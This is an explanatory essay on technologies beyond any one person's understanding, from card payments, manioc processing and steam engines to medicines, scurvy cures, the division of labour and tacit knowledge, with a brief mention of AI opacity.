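# Technology beyond any one person's understanding, before AI and since

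## What it means for a technology to be understood

Most modern technology is beyond any one person's understanding, including that of the people who build it. This was already true of telephone networks, airliners and banking software before artificial intelligence (AI) became part of daily life. Paying by card in a shop, for example, relies on technology that no one person fully understands.

A card payment usually involves four parties, according to *What's behind a card payment?* (2025), a guide from Spain's central bank, Banco de España: the cardholder, the bank that issued the card (the issuer), the merchant, and the merchant's bank (the acquirer). A card brand such as Visa or Mastercard sets rules that bind both banks. Payment Expert's *Four party card model explained* (2026) describes how the shop's terminal sends a request to the acquirer, which forwards it through the brand's network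 to the issuer. The issuer's system checks whether the card is valid, whether the account has enough money or credit, and whether the purchase shows signs of fraud. The approval or refusal returns along the same route, typically within a few seconds. The money moves a day or two later.

Meanwhile, the chip in the card computes a one-time cryptographic code for every purchase, using the details of the purchase and a secret key that it shares with the issuing bank. *What is EMV*, a page from EMVCo, the consortium that maintains the card standard, presents this code as a defence against counterfeit and stolen cards. *SoK* (2025), a survey of attacks on contactless cards by Hofmeier, Basin and colleagues, explains that the shop's terminal passes the code along but cannot check it because it does not have the key. In many transactions the card also produces a digital signature, which the terminal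 can check to confirm that the card is genuine.

The cashier knows none of this and needs to know only what to do when the screen shows "declined". A programmer at the issuing bank may know its confidential fraud checks in detail but have only a vague idea of how the chip protects its key. The engineer who designed the chip knows how it does so but probably could not say why the bank turned down a particular customer. Philosophers and psychologists call this a division of cognitive labour, in which people specialise in what they know and rely on others for the rest.

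### Explaining, predicting, repairing

Philosophers have written much more about what it takes to understand something in science than about what it takes to understand a machine, as de Jong and De Haro point out in *Technological Understanding* (2025). They propose that understanding a technology is the ability to see how to use it to achieve a practical aim, and that people can have more or less of this ability.

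How well someone needs to understand a technology depends on their role. A taxi driver may understand a car well enough to drive it but not know what to do when it breaks down, and the owner of a shipyard may know exactly what a vessel can do without being able to sail it. *A Contextual Approach to Technological Understanding and Its Assessment* (de Jong and De Haro, 2025), which gives both examples, also proposes testing understanding with what-if questions. Someone who understands a device should be able to say roughly what would happen if part of it changed, or if someone used it for a different purpose, without having to try it.

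On this account the taxi driver does understand the car, in the way that driving requires. That seems right, but it makes it hard to say what the driver lacks when the car breaks down. It helps to separate three abilities: explaining how a thing works, predicting what it will do, and repairing or rebuilding it. Explaining a hospital's MRI scanner, for instance, means saying what each part does. The main magnet polarises the tissue, a set of coils evens out the magnetic field, and another system picks out the region to scan. A person could learn all that from a book and still be unable to repair a broken scanner.

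A good car mechanic has all three abilities, which may be why everyday speech has a single word for them. But a person can easily have one without the others. Life insurers, for example, predict deaths without explaining them. Weaver (1948) observed in *Science and Complexity* that an insurance company has no knowledge of when any one customer will die, but has dependable knowledge of how often deaths will occur among its customers as a whole, even when the individual deaths are unexplained.

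People often fix a computer by turning it off and on again, without learning what was wrong. *Microreboot*, by Candea, Kawamoto and colleagues, reports that rebooting also clears many failures in large internet systems, even when nobody knows the cause. It cites an estimate that up to 80% of the bugs that appear in running systems have no fix available at the time of failure, so operators restore the service first and look for the cause afterwards. Rebooting works because it returns software to its starting state, which is often the state its makers understand and have tested best. When Candea and colleagues restarted only individual components of an experimental auction site, they cured most of the failures that a full reboot would have cured, about ten times faster and still without a diagnosis.

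People who work in laboratories can often explain equipment that they couldn't repair. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig describes a particle physics experiment at Stanford whose report had 99 authors. He writes that neither the experimenters nor the theorists who would interpret their results were competent to design, build and maintain the equipment that all this work depended on.

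### Four situations

"Nobody understands it" can describe four different situations, and the right response depends on which one applies.

In distributed knowledge, someone understands each part but nobody understands the whole. Hardwig's experiment is an example, since many of its authors would not have known how a given number in their own article came about. This is unsurprising given the scale of the work. Making the equipment took about 50 person-years, collecting the data took perhaps 50 more, and one of the five analysis groups spent about 60 on roughly a third of the data. The remedy is coordination. People who know different parts need a way to find each other and rules for where their parts meet. The published standard for card payments is one such remedy.

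Coordination cannot help when knowledge has been lost, meaning that somebody once understood a technology and nobody now does. When the US National Nuclear Security Administration decided in 2000 to resume making Fogbank, a secret material in nuclear warheads, it had lost virtually all its knowledge of how to do so, according to The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reports that the agency had closed the plant, experienced staff had retired, and few records of the process existed. Staff eventually reconstructed the process from the surviving records, and the agency maintains that the new Fogbank is at least as good as the old. It is easier to prevent such a loss by writing things down and having the people who know teach their successors before they leave.

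An unforeseen interaction occurs when people understand the parts of a technology but nobody expects how the parts behave together. On 10 June 2000, the day it opened, the London Millennium Footbridge began to move sideways under the people walking across it. *The London Millennium Footbridge* (Dallard, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2001) describes the research and repairs that followed. The designers knew about steel and knew that people walk, but they had not expected that a crowd walking out of step could set the bridge swinging. Tests showed that pedestrians act as "negative dampers", in the phrase of Ingenia's *Stabilising the London Millennium Bridge*. Each one slightly reduces the structure's natural resistance to swaying, and past a critical number of people the movement builds up. The University of Bristol's *The London Millennium Bridge wobble finally explained* summarises later research,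 which traced the effect to people trying not to fall over and found that many other bridges have swayed in a similar way. The remedy for unforeseen interactions is to test the whole system under realistic conditions and leave a margin for what the tests miss. For the footbridge, the margin was extra damping.

The last situation is the unexplained technique, a method that works reliably although nobody knows why. Photocopiers and laser printers use the electric charge that materials exchange when they touch. People have studied this effect for more than 2,000 years and still do not fully understand it, according to Physics World's *Contact electrification explained at last*. Only research can supply the explanation, and it tends to do so piece by piece. *An Electrifying Turn in an Age-Old Quest* (2025), from the Institute of Science and Technology Austria (ISTA), describes experiments in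 which a sample's earlier contacts governed how it exchanged charge. ISTA's *Colliding Dust and the Sparks of Creation* (2026) reports that physicists at the institute found that carbon-based molecules from the surroundings, stuck to the surface, determine which way charge flows between grains of the same insulating material.

The cases differed in what was missing. The weapons agency could not rebuild what it had once made, the bridge's designers could not predict how it would behave, and the users of contact charging could not fully explain it. At Stanford, the group had all these abilities, but no one person did. A good remedy for one case may therefore not help in another. Better records would have saved the weapons agency a great deal of trouble, but a printer company with flawless manufacturing records would be no closer to knowing why the charge moves as it does. A single technology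 can also be in several of these situations at once, as old ones often are.

### Size and interaction

Size alone does not explain this difficulty, as Weaver, a mathematician at the Rockefeller Foundation, showed with the example of a billiard table. Nineteenth-century physics could predict the path of one ball very well, and the paths of two or three with some effort. With ten or fifteen, the calculation becomes hopeless in practice, though nothing about it is mysterious. With millions of balls rolling at random on an enormous table, prediction becomes easier again, because statistics can give the average number that strike a stretch of the rail each second, or the average distance a ball travels between collisions, even though nobody can follow a particular ball.

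The arithmetic is simplest for the insurance company. Suppose it has *n* customers, each with the same probability *p* of dying this year, and that no death makes another more or less likely. The company should expect *np* deaths, with a typical deviation of √(*np*(1 − *p*)). If *p* is 1 in 100, then 10,000 customers means about 100 deaths, give or take 10. A million customers means about 10,000 deaths, give or take 100. With a hundred times as many customers, the company's relative error falls from 10% to 1%.

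All of this depends on the deaths being independent. Suppose an epidemic raises the correlation between any two customers' deaths from zero to 0.01, a link almost too weak to notice. The company with a million customers should still expect about 10,000 deaths, but the typical deviation is now also about 10,000, so the forecast is no longer useful. Signing up more customers barely reduces the relative error.

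Weaver called the random billiard table a problem of "disorganized complexity". He contrasted it with "organized complexity", in which many factors affect one another in a structured way, so their effects do not average out. His examples include the price of wheat, the ageing of the body and the stabilising of a currency. Statistical methods fail even for the billiard table if someone lines the balls up in a row and sends them along parallel paths, because the balls then never collide. Weaver thought that science had 50 years to learn to deal with organized complexity, and he hoped that electronic computers and teams of specialists from many fields would help.

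Card payment technology is large, and its parts depend on one another. Hofmeier and colleagues put the number of cards that follow the standard at 12.8 billion, but that number alone is no great obstacle to understanding, since one card works much like another. The contactless protocol is harder to understand. It has eight variants and many configuration options, and its specification fills more than 2,500 pages in 15 books with many cross-references. A change on one page may affect another, and a reader has to keep both in mind to tell whether it does.

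### Relying on those who know

A cashier who hands over the shopping because the screen shows "approved" relies on checks that neither the cashier nor the terminal could carry out. Hardwig's paper is about whether such reliance can be rational. He begins with his own beliefs that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because the carburettor needs rebuilding. He has no evidence of his own for either. He can imagine gathering evidence for any one of his beliefs, but he would not live long enough to do it for all of them.

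Philosophers call his situation epistemic dependence. In Hardwig's formula, a layperson B has good reasons to believe that an expert A has good reasons to believe some claim. B's reasons are not evidence for the claim itself. The case that smoking causes cancer gets no stronger when B learns that A has studied it. A chain of such appeals must therefore end with someone who has the evidence. Hardwig nonetheless argues that B's belief is rational, even if B could never do the research or follow A's reasoning. Otherwise most beliefs in any complex culture would be irrational, and people would become less rational as their culture learned more. Someone who instead insisted on thinking for themselves in every field would end up with crude and untested opinions in nearly all of them.

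Hardwig acknowledges that laypeople can struggle to find "good reasons" for trusting an expert. To tell whether a doctor is competent, a patient would generally need to know what doctors know. The patient can ask other doctors, but would then have to judge their competence too. When the best experts disagree, the layperson has no method for choosing between them. A layperson can sometimes detect bias or bad faith, and Hardwig thinks this matters more to outsiders than to fellow experts, who can test an argument on its merits whatever the motives behind it.

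Hardwig then uses the physics experiment to ask who knows a result when nobody holds all the evidence for it. Either a person can know something "vicariously", without having the evidence or perhaps even fully understanding the claim, or the community knows it, though no single member does. Hardwig leaves the choice to the reader. Much the same choice arises for card payments, which a large number of people together keep running, though nobody understands them from end to end.

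Hardwig writes about belief in what experts assert, but people also rely on a machine because it has worked before. The cashier's confidence probably comes from that experience. With an unexplained technique, a record of success may be all that anyone has, since even the person at the end of the chain can show only that it works, not why.

People have long lived with technology they could not explain, predict or repair themselves. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has called AI's opacity "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". What did people rely on instead of their own understanding, and does that change with AI?

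## Crafts, engines and medicines that worked without an explanation (antiquity to today)

For most of history, people who could not explain a technique relied on it because it had worked before. They also improved techniques without being able to explain them. Someone copies a method and changes it slightly, on purpose or by mistake, and others copy whichever version seems to work better. Over many generations, this can produce an excellent method that none of its users could have invented or can explain.

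Researchers call the process cumulative cultural evolution, and they disagree about how much understanding it requires. On the "cognitive niche" view, people improve their tools because they understand cause and effect well enough to redesign them. On the "cultural niche" view, good tools result from many small changes that their users understand poorly or not at all.

### Manioc

Manioc, or cassava, is a starchy root that feeds people across the tropics. Its bitter varieties release cyanide when crushed or chewed. According to The Conversation's *Cassava*, ancient Amazonians devised a long procedure to remove the poison, and nobody knows how they first did it.

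Joseph Henrich, a professor of human evolutionary biology, describes one version in a book chapter excerpted in the University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?* Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon scrape and grate the roots, then wash them to separate the liquid, the starch and the fibre. They boil the liquid into a drink, but leave the starch and fibre for two more days before baking them. The work takes about a quarter of their day.

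Henrich imagines a mother who saves time by only boiling the food. This removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate sickness, so it would seem to work as well as the full procedure. Years or decades later her family would develop goitre, nerve damage or paralysed legs, and she would have little reason to blame a food they had always eaten. She would probably never have seen cyanide poisoning, because the full procedure prevents it. Henrich calls such procedures "causally opaque" and argues that people do better to copy them on trust than to rely on their own judgement.

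Mercier and Morin, in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, doubt that trust explains so much. The laborious early steps have an obvious reward, since they remove the bitterness. The later wait takes time but little effort. Darna Dufour, who did most of the primary research on the procedure, told them that the wait gives the bread a sourdough taste and a texture that Tukanoans prefer. They concede that this preference may come from generations of copying, and suggest testing this by offering people from other cultures bread made with and without the wait.

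If they are right, the women have a good reason to wait, but the reason is taste rather than cyanide. A cook who found a quicker way to get the same taste could still poison her family.

### A wheel that got faster

Nobody recorded how the manioc procedure developed, so the argument is hard to settle. In 2019 Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi published an experiment that let them watch a technique improve. French university students tried to make a wheel roll faster down a one-metre sloping track. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could be set at any of 12 positions, giving 12⁴ = 20,736 possible arrangements.

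The wheel's speed depends on its centre of mass and its moment of inertia, a measure of how hard it is to spin. Extra weight towards the top and right gives the wheel a better start, because that weight falls as the wheel begins to turn. The moment of inertia is lowest when the weights sit close to the axle, so the best arrangement is a compromise between a better start and a wheel that is easier to spin.

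Each student had five tries, then passed the last two arrangements and their speeds to the next student in a chain of five. The students earned money for their own wheels and for their successor's. After their tries, they predicted which wheel in each of ten pairs would be faster, or answered "no difference". Five pairs differed in moment of inertia and five in centre of mass.

Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It* reported that, across 14 chains, the average speed rose from 123.6 metres per hour for the first students to 145.7 for the fifth. The maximum was about 154. Each chain tried at most 25 of the 20,736 possible arrangements, yet the improvement closed about 70% of the gap between the first students' average and the maximum. Understanding did not improve, as the first students averaged 4.60 out of 10 on the test and the fifth averaged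 4.47.

In another 14 chains, each student could also write a short theory for the next student. Speed rose at a similar rate, and understanding again barely changed, although the last students in these chains did slightly better on the test. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, only six received one that covered both principles. Fifteen learned only about inertia, 17 only about the centre of mass, and 18 received something irrelevant. Students whose theory covered one principle understood that principle better than students with no theory, but understood the other worse. This was probably because the theory narrowed what they tried. Students who had read that the weights should sit close to the axle mostly built balanced wheels, so they had little chance to see what an unbalanced one could do.

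Olivier Morin, one of the two sceptics about manioc, admired the experiment but told Scientific American that imperfect understanding is not the same as none. He pointed out that the students did not tinker at random, since they avoided arrangements that reduced both acceleration and speed. Derex and his colleagues accept that intelligence plays some part. Boyd still thinks the evidence favours culture, and cites an earlier experiment in which people built virtual totem poles. Those who could learn from others had a greater advantage when the task was more complicated.

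A group in Lyon that included the psychologist François Osiurak suspected that the test was flawed. "No difference" was never the correct answer, so students who expected all three answers to be equally common could have got about a third of the questions wrong for that reason alone. Springer Nature Communities' *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* describes how the group rebuilt the wheel and wrote two new tests of 24 questions without that option. This time, students' understanding improved as the wheel got faster.

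In *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (2024), Högberg, Lombard and colleagues ran a third version of the experiment with 90 participants in Gothenburg. They also removed the "no difference" option, yet scores on the ten-pair test still had no relation to wheel speed. But the theories that participants wrote improved over the first four generations, and better theories went with faster wheels. Högberg and colleagues concluded that the original test was flawed because it asked people to compare wheels when they had practised building them.

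The wheel got faster in all three experiments. Whether people came to understand it better seems to depend on how the researchers measured understanding, so the flat scores from 2019 are weak evidence that people learned nothing. The later experiments show that understanding grew alongside speed, but not that better understanding made the wheel faster.

Working craftspeople also seem to only partly understand what they make. ASU News' *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (2021) describes interviews with 64 skilled bow makers among the Hadza, a people of northern Tanzania who get most of their meat by hunting with bows. The researchers asked, for example, whether an arrow would fly faster, slower or the same if the bow took more strength to pull. The bow makers understood some of the mechanical trade-offs but not others, and some of their design choices seemed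 to follow custom. Older men knew no more than younger ones, although boys begin making bows as young as three. Interviews probably miss some of what a bow maker knows, since part of any craft is tacit knowledge, which its holder cannot fully put into words.

### The steam engine

Engineers improved the steam engine for more than a century before anyone had a general theory of it. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water from an English coal mine by 1712. It spread slowly in Cornwall, where coal was expensive. According to the Cornish Mining World Heritage Site, Cornwall had five Newcomen engines in 1727 and only about 20 in 1740. James Watt understood part of the problem. He saw that Newcomen's engine wasted steam by cooling and reheating its cylinder at every stroke, so his much more economical design, patented in 1769, condensed the steam in a separate vessel.

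Cornish mines later made trial and error unusually systematic. From 1811, the mine manager Joel Lean published regular reports on how much water each engine lifted per bushel of coal. Engineers at rival mines could see which engine did best and copy it, much as the students copied arrangements of weights. By the 1840s, the average engine did roughly three times as much work per bushel.

In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot complained that people were still trying to improve steam engines almost by chance. He wanted to know whether there was a limit to how much they could be improved, which trial and error could not settle. In *How Analogy Helped Create the New Science of Thermodynamics*, Norton (2022) credits Carnot with a very general theory of the efficiency of heat engines. The theory rests on the idea of a reversible process, which Norton calls internally contradictory because such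 a process must stay in perfect balance and yet change.

Carnot concluded that the most work an engine can get from a given amount of heat depends only on the temperatures it runs between. In modern terms, the greatest possible efficiency is 1 − *T*c/*T*h, where *T*c and *T*h are the absolute temperatures of the cold and hot sides. With steam at 100°C and a condenser at 20°C, the limit is 1 − 293/373, or about 21%. With steam at 180°C, it is about 35%. This helps explain why high-pressure steam, which is hotter, worked so well in Cornwall. Carnot thought heat was an indestructible fluid, and physicists did not correct that part of his theory until about 1850.

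### Aspirin and anaesthetics

Medicines are harder than engines to judge by results, because patients differ and many recover without treatment. In 1763 the English clergyman Edward Stone reported that he had given powdered willow bark to about 50 people with fevers, with great success. He had tried it partly because it tasted like cinchona bark, a known fever remedy, and partly because he believed that cures often lie near the causes of disease. Willows grow in damp places, where fevers were common. The second reason was a poor one, but willow bark does contain a chemical relative of aspirin.

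Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899. In 1971 the pharmacologist John Vane showed that it stops the body from making prostaglandins, substances that contribute to pain, fever and inflammation. Others soon found that aspirin attaches a small chemical group to the enzyme that makes prostaglandins. A crystal structure published in 1995 showed how this group blocks the channel through which the enzyme takes in its raw material. Sources date the explanation to either 1971 or 1995, depending on the level of detail required. The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain uses the term "intellectual debt" for what society accrues while it uses an answer it cannot yet explain.

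Vane's discovery also explained aspirin's side effects. Prostaglandins help protect the stomach, and a closely related substance helps blood to clot, so the action that relieves pain can also cause bleeding. Doctors use the effect on clotting when they prescribe small daily doses to people who have had a heart attack.

General anaesthesia has gone without a full explanation for longer. The dentist William Morton demonstrated ether in a Boston operating theatre in 1846. Around 1900 Hans Meyer and Ernest Overton independently noticed that the more readily an anaesthetic dissolves in oil, the less of it a patient needs, so for decades many researchers thought anaesthetics worked by dissolving in the fatty membranes of nerve cells. In 1984 Nicholas Franks and William Lieb showed that anaesthetics also act on a protein with no membrane around it, at doses close to those that put animals to sleep,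 and researchers turned their attention to proteins.

By 2025 researchers knew many of the proteins involved in anaesthesia. Propofol, a common injected anaesthetic, strengthens the effect of a chemical that quietens nerve cells, while ketamine mainly blocks a receptor that excites them. In 2026 researchers still do not agree on how these effects cause a loss of consciousness. Some emphasise the circuits that control sleep and waking, and others emphasise a breakdown in communication between brain regions. A complete answer may require a better theory of consciousness.

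Anaesthetists can nevertheless predict what their drugs will do. For example, they know the concentration of each gas at which half of patients no longer move when a surgeon cuts the skin. They adjust the dose for age and health, watch breathing and blood pressure throughout, and can stop the drug if something goes wrong. Their confidence rests on this experience and control, much of which came from early failures, such as the death of 15-year-old Hannah Greener under chloroform in January 1848, months after doctors began using it.

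### How the navy lost a cure for scurvy

Scurvy, which causes weakness and bleeding gums, killed sailors on long voyages for centuries. In 1747 James Lind, a Royal Navy surgeon, divided 12 sick sailors into pairs and gave each pair a different remedy. The two who ate oranges and lemons recovered fastest. Lind did not conclude that scurvy came from a lack of something in fruit, and he recommended preserving the juice by heating it for hours, which destroys much of its vitamin C. The navy began issuing lemon juice generally in 1795, and scurvy almost disappeared from its ships.

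In the 1860s the navy replaced Mediterranean lemons with limes from British colonies in the West Indies. Many doctors believed that acid prevented scurvy, and limes are very acidic. But limes contain much less vitamin C than lemons, and the juice lost more of it through contact with air and copper during processing. Hardly anyone noticed, because steamships had shortened voyages and most crews reached fresh food before scurvy could develop.

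In 1875 a British naval expedition set out for the Arctic with lime juice on board, and many of its men developed scurvy. Doctors increasingly doubted the old cure. Some blamed tainted tinned meat, a theory that still influenced polar explorers in the early 20th century. In 1907 Axel Holst and Theodor Frølich gave guinea pigs scurvy by restricting their diet, which provided a way to test foods against the disease. Harriette Chick and her colleagues in London used such tests during the First World War to show that lime juice was far less effective than lemon juice. Chemists identified vitamin C in 1932.

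The navy's cure for scurvy worked as long as the navy kept using the same fruit and treating it the same way. The navy didn't know which property of lemons mattered, so it could not predict what a change of fruit would do. The theory that acid was the cure made things worse, because it gave people a reason to think the change was safe.

### When people could manage without an explanation

People managed best without an explanation when they changed a technique slowly, tried it many times, could see when it failed, and used it in stable surroundings. The navy changed the fruit, its source and the length of voyages within a few decades, so when scurvy returned, it was hard to tell which change had caused it. Cornish engineers could also make mistakes, but Lean's next report would show if an engine had burned too much coal.

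Rare or delayed harm is much harder to see. Aspirin had been on sale for about 80 years before studies linked it to Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness in children recovering from flu or chickenpox. Millions of parents had given their children aspirin, but hardly any of them would have seen a case. Researchers found the connection only by comparing sick and healthy children.

Repeated trials can also fail when a wrong answer looks right. In *Cognitive appeal promotes the persistence of inefficient solutions*, Saral, Singh and colleagues (2026) had 480 people play a game in which they fed coloured nutrients to nine plants and passed advice to later players. The best solution was to give every plant one cheap blue nutrient, but scores included some random variation, as results in medicine do. When all the plants were grey, scores rose over four generations of players. When the plants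 had colours, many players matched the nutrients to them, for example by mixing red and blue for a purple flower. The most common matching solutions cost about five times as much as the best one, and scores did not rise significantly. Players with coloured plants were just as likely as those with grey plants to learn from the highest scorer, but they tried fewer solutions.

Long use is therefore weak evidence that a method works. Saral and colleagues mention bloodletting and divination as burdensome practices that survived without achieving their stated purpose. But it can be hard for an outsider to tell whether such a practice is useful. Naskapi hunters in Labrador read the cracks in a heated caribou shoulder blade as a map of where to hunt. Henrich suggests that this may have helped them, though not for the reason they believed, by making their choices random so that the caribou could not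 learn which places to avoid.

Whether old instructions still apply depends on how stable the surroundings are. Roberts-Gaal, Bolic and Cushman (2025), in *Environmental variability shapes the representational format of cultural learning*, tested this with 1,093 people in a fishing game that ran for six generations. Players chose a bait, caught a fish, and left advice for the next generation, and the researchers were more likely to pass on the advice of successful players. In half the groups, each bait kept catching the same fish. Nearly all the final messages in these groups named a bait, fewer than a quarter named a fish, and players' choices improved over the generations. In the other groups, the fish that each bait caught changed every generation. Their messages more often said which fish to aim for or which bait caught it, but the advice about bait was often out of date and players did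 not improve significantly.

Manioc shows what can happen when surroundings change in real life rather than in a game. *Konzo* (Nzwalo and Cliff, 2011) reviews outbreaks of a disease that suddenly and permanently weakens and stiffens the legs. It follows several weeks of eating poorly processed bitter manioc with too little protein, so the harm can come much sooner than in Henrich's example. Outbreaks occur in poor parts of rural Africa when drought, war or crop failure leaves people with little else to eat and they take short cuts in preparing the roots. During a severe drought in Mozambique in 1981, more than 1,000 people developed konzo, and health workers at first suspected a virus. According to Nzwalo and Cliff, short cuts are not always to blame, because drought can raise the level of poison in the roots so far that the traditional methods no longer remove enough of it.

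## Division of labour, from the pin factory to global supply chains (1776–2026)

A Tukanoan woman making manioc bread carries out every step herself, even if she cannot explain what each step does. A factory worker usually carries out one step of many, using materials supplied by people who may live on another continent.

The Scottish philosopher Adam Smith (1776) showed how far the division of labour had gone in pin-making, a small trade, in *Of the Causes of Improvement in the productive Powers of Labour*, the first book of *The Wealth of Nations*. One man drew out the wire, another straightened it, a third cut it, and so on for about 18 operations. Smith had seen a poor workshop where ten men made more than 48,000 pins a day, or about 4,800 each. He thought a man with no training in the trade could hardly make one pin a day alone, and certainly not 20. By his estimate, dividing the work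 let each man make at least 240 times as many pins as he could have made alone.

Smith gave three reasons for this. Workers became more dexterous, they lost no time in moving between tasks, and they invented machines. He illustrated dexterity with nail-making. A blacksmith who had never made nails could produce 200 or 300 bad ones in a day, and one who made them now and then could produce 1,000 at most. Boys who had never done any other work made more than 2,300.

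Smith's example of invention was a boy who had to open and shut a valve on an early steam engine each time the piston rose or fell. The boy tied a string from the valve's handle to another part of the engine, so that the engine worked the valve and he could go off to play. The story is probably a legend, but machines did transform pin-making. A later editor of Smith's book noted that 1,000 people were making 25 tons of pins a week, whereas 4,200 people in Smith's day had made about a seventh as much. Output per worker had risen about 29-fold.

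In Book V of *The Wealth of Nations*, Smith took a much darker view of the same kind of work. He argued that a man who spends his life on one or two simple operations never meets a difficulty, so he loses the habit of working out how to overcome one and usually becomes about as "stupid and ignorant" as a person can be. Smith expected this to happen to most working people in every advanced society unless governments made some effort to prevent it. According to *Adam Smith on Public Provision of Education*, schooling was one of his remedies, though he was sceptical of having the state provide it.

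Scholars have argued over whether Smith's inventive boy and his stupefied workman contradict each other. Smith had figures for pin production but no comparable evidence about workers' minds. His comparison with simpler societies is more persuasive. He wrote in *Wealth of Nations* that each man in those societies could do almost everything any other man did, so everyone had considerable knowledge but hardly anyone was highly knowledgeable. Division of labour increases the range of things a society can do, but most of its members spend their days on fewer tasks.

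Even a labourer's coarse woollen coat required a shepherd, a dyer, a spinner, a weaver and many others. The shepherd's shears alone required a miner, a brickmaker, a smith and the people who built and tended the furnace. Hardly any of these people knew one another, and nobody told them all how much wool, dye and iron to produce.

### What a price passes on

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek asked how people fit their plans together when no one has all the relevant facts. If one mind had them all, he wrote, the rest would be a problem in mathematics. Many of these facts are local and short-lived, such as which machine is idle or which cargo ship is about to sail half empty. A central planner could not collect them as statistics, because statistics lump together things that differ in quality or location. Hayek concluded that the people on the spot should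 make the decisions, but that they also need to know something about the rest of the economy.

Hayek's example was tin. Suppose somebody finds a new use for tin, or one of its sources shuts down. Hayek thought it very significant that the cause does not matter. Either way, tin becomes scarcer, its price rises, and everyone who uses it has a reason to use less. Some users switch to substitutes, whose prices then rise too, so the users of those substitutes also economise. The adjustment spreads through the whole economy although hardly anyone taking part knows what started it.

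In a made-up example, replacing a crate of tin with glass would cost a canning company an extra £20, while replacing it in bearings would cost an engine maker an extra £300. If the price of a crate rises by £50, the canning company switches to glass and the engine maker keeps buying tin. The tin goes to the company that would find it harder to replace, and neither company needs to know that the other exists.

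Hayek compared people who respond to prices to an engineer watching the hands of a few dials. They can adjust correctly to a shortage without being able to explain or predict it. He did not think the adjustments were perfect, and he noted that rigid prices guide people less well.

He also argued that supplies stay steady because people make new arrangements every day, with "B stepping in at once when A fails to deliver", and not because random troubles average out, as deaths do for Weaver's insurance company. This assumes that another supplier is available when one fails.

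### A pencil and a toaster

Leonard Read, who founded the Foundation for Economic Education to promote free markets, made a similar case for a general audience. In *I, Pencil* (1958), an essay narrated by a pencil, he maintained that no single person on earth knew how to make one, although American factories made about 1.5 billion a year. The pencil's wood was cedar from California and Oregon. Its "lead" was graphite from Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, mixed with clay from Mississippi, and its eraser contained pumice from Italy and rapeseed oil from the Dutch East Indies. Read also counted among the contributors the people who made the loggers' rope, grew their coffee and kept the lighthouses that guided the ships.

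Read's claim is true only if the maker must also produce the materials and the tools, and by that standard nobody knows how to make a cup of coffee either. Someone who bought the wood, graphite and glue could presumably make a usable pencil at home.

Read then argued that governments should leave people free to organise such work, including mail delivery, for themselves. That conclusion does not follow from the fact that no one person has all the know-how. A pencil company plans its own production closely, and the lighthouse keepers on Read's list often worked for governments.

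Half a century later, a British design student tested something like Read's claim. The Victoria and Albert Museum's record of *The Toaster Project* describes how Thomas Thwaites bought a toaster for £3.94 in 2008, took it apart and tried to make his own from raw materials. He had chosen the cheapest one he could find, expecting it to be the simplest. Thwaites (2010), in *How I built a toaster*, recalled his dismay at finding 400 parts made from more than 100 materials. Machine Design's *A toast to reverse engineering* gives the number of parts as 157, perhaps because they were counted differently. Thwaites decided to attempt only five materials: steel, mica, plastic, copper and nickel.

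A professor of mineral extraction explained to Thwaites how people make steel, and a former miner helped him get a suitcase of iron ore. Thwaites found modern metallurgy textbooks useless because they had no instructions for someone without a smelting plant. A woodcut in a very old textbook was more useful, and he built a furnace similar to the one it showed, with a leaf blower instead of bellows. After a day and half a night of smelting, he had a lump that was not usable iron. He finally made usable iron with a microwave oven, an idea he took from an industrial patent.

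The other materials also required compromises. He recovered copper from acidic water in an old mine on Anglesey and found mica in Scotland. Britain had no nickel mine, so he bought commemorative nickel coins from a Canadian seller, according to Make's *Text Tool* (2011). BP would not give him a jug of oil to make plastic, and snails ate the case he made from potato starch, so he melted down discarded plastic instead.

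The project took nine months and cost £1,187.54 in direct spending, about 300 times the price of the original. Thwaites had no rubber to insulate the wires, but he plugged the toaster in anyway. It worked for about five seconds before the heating element melted.

Thwaites relied on trains, a microwave oven and other people's coins, so even this toaster was hardly a solo effort. He had learned from the professor and the patent how iron-making worked, but still had to experiment with different ores, crucibles and heating times before he could do it. He remarked that the smaller the scale he wanted to work on, the further back in time he had to go. Few of the people who run modern steelworks have any reason to know how to smelt a suitcase of ore.

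### Knowledge that is hard to write down

Read assumed that somebody held each piece of know-how. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi gave a reason to doubt that somebody always will. He wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell", and he called this kind of knowledge tacit.

One of his examples was riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers towards that side, and the curve brings the bicycle upright again. At speed *v* and lean angle *θ*, the curve that balances the rider has a radius of *v*²/(*g* tan *θ*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. At twice the speed, the same lean needs a curve with four times the radius. Most cyclists have never heard of this rule, and learning it from a book does not teach someone to ride.

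People pass on such skills mainly by working together, so a skill can disappear when nobody practises it for a generation. Polanyi gave the violins of Stradivari as an example of a lost art, but violinists in blind tests published in 2012 and 2014 mostly preferred new instruments, which weakens his example.

The sociologist Harry Collins found a better example in laser physics. In the early 1970s several British laboratories were trying to copy the TEA (transversely excited atmospheric) laser, a powerful gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had developed. Physicists had published descriptions of the design. Collins visited the British laboratories and reported in 1974 that none had built a working laser from written sources alone, or by learning from a go-between who had not built one. The successful groups had all been in touch with people who already had a working laser, through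 visits, telephone calls or staff transfers, and some groups failed even with that help.

Rivalry was part of the trouble, since physicists did not always answer competitors' questions fully. But some could not have answered fully even if they had wanted to. Collins later described how the laser worked only if the wire between a capacitor and an electrode was short. Some early builders passed on this detail without knowing it was essential, because they had kept the wire short only by copying the awkward position in which others mounted the capacitor.

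In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi extended this argument to nuclear weapons, which people often say the world cannot "uninvent". After interviewing designers at American weapons laboratories, they concluded that designing a bomb takes judgement as well as documents. Designers had developed that judgement over years of working with experienced colleagues and comparing their predictions with test explosions. The United States stopped testing in 1992. If a whole generation of designers retired without training replacements, later designers would inherit the blueprints and computer programs but would have to relearn much of the skill.

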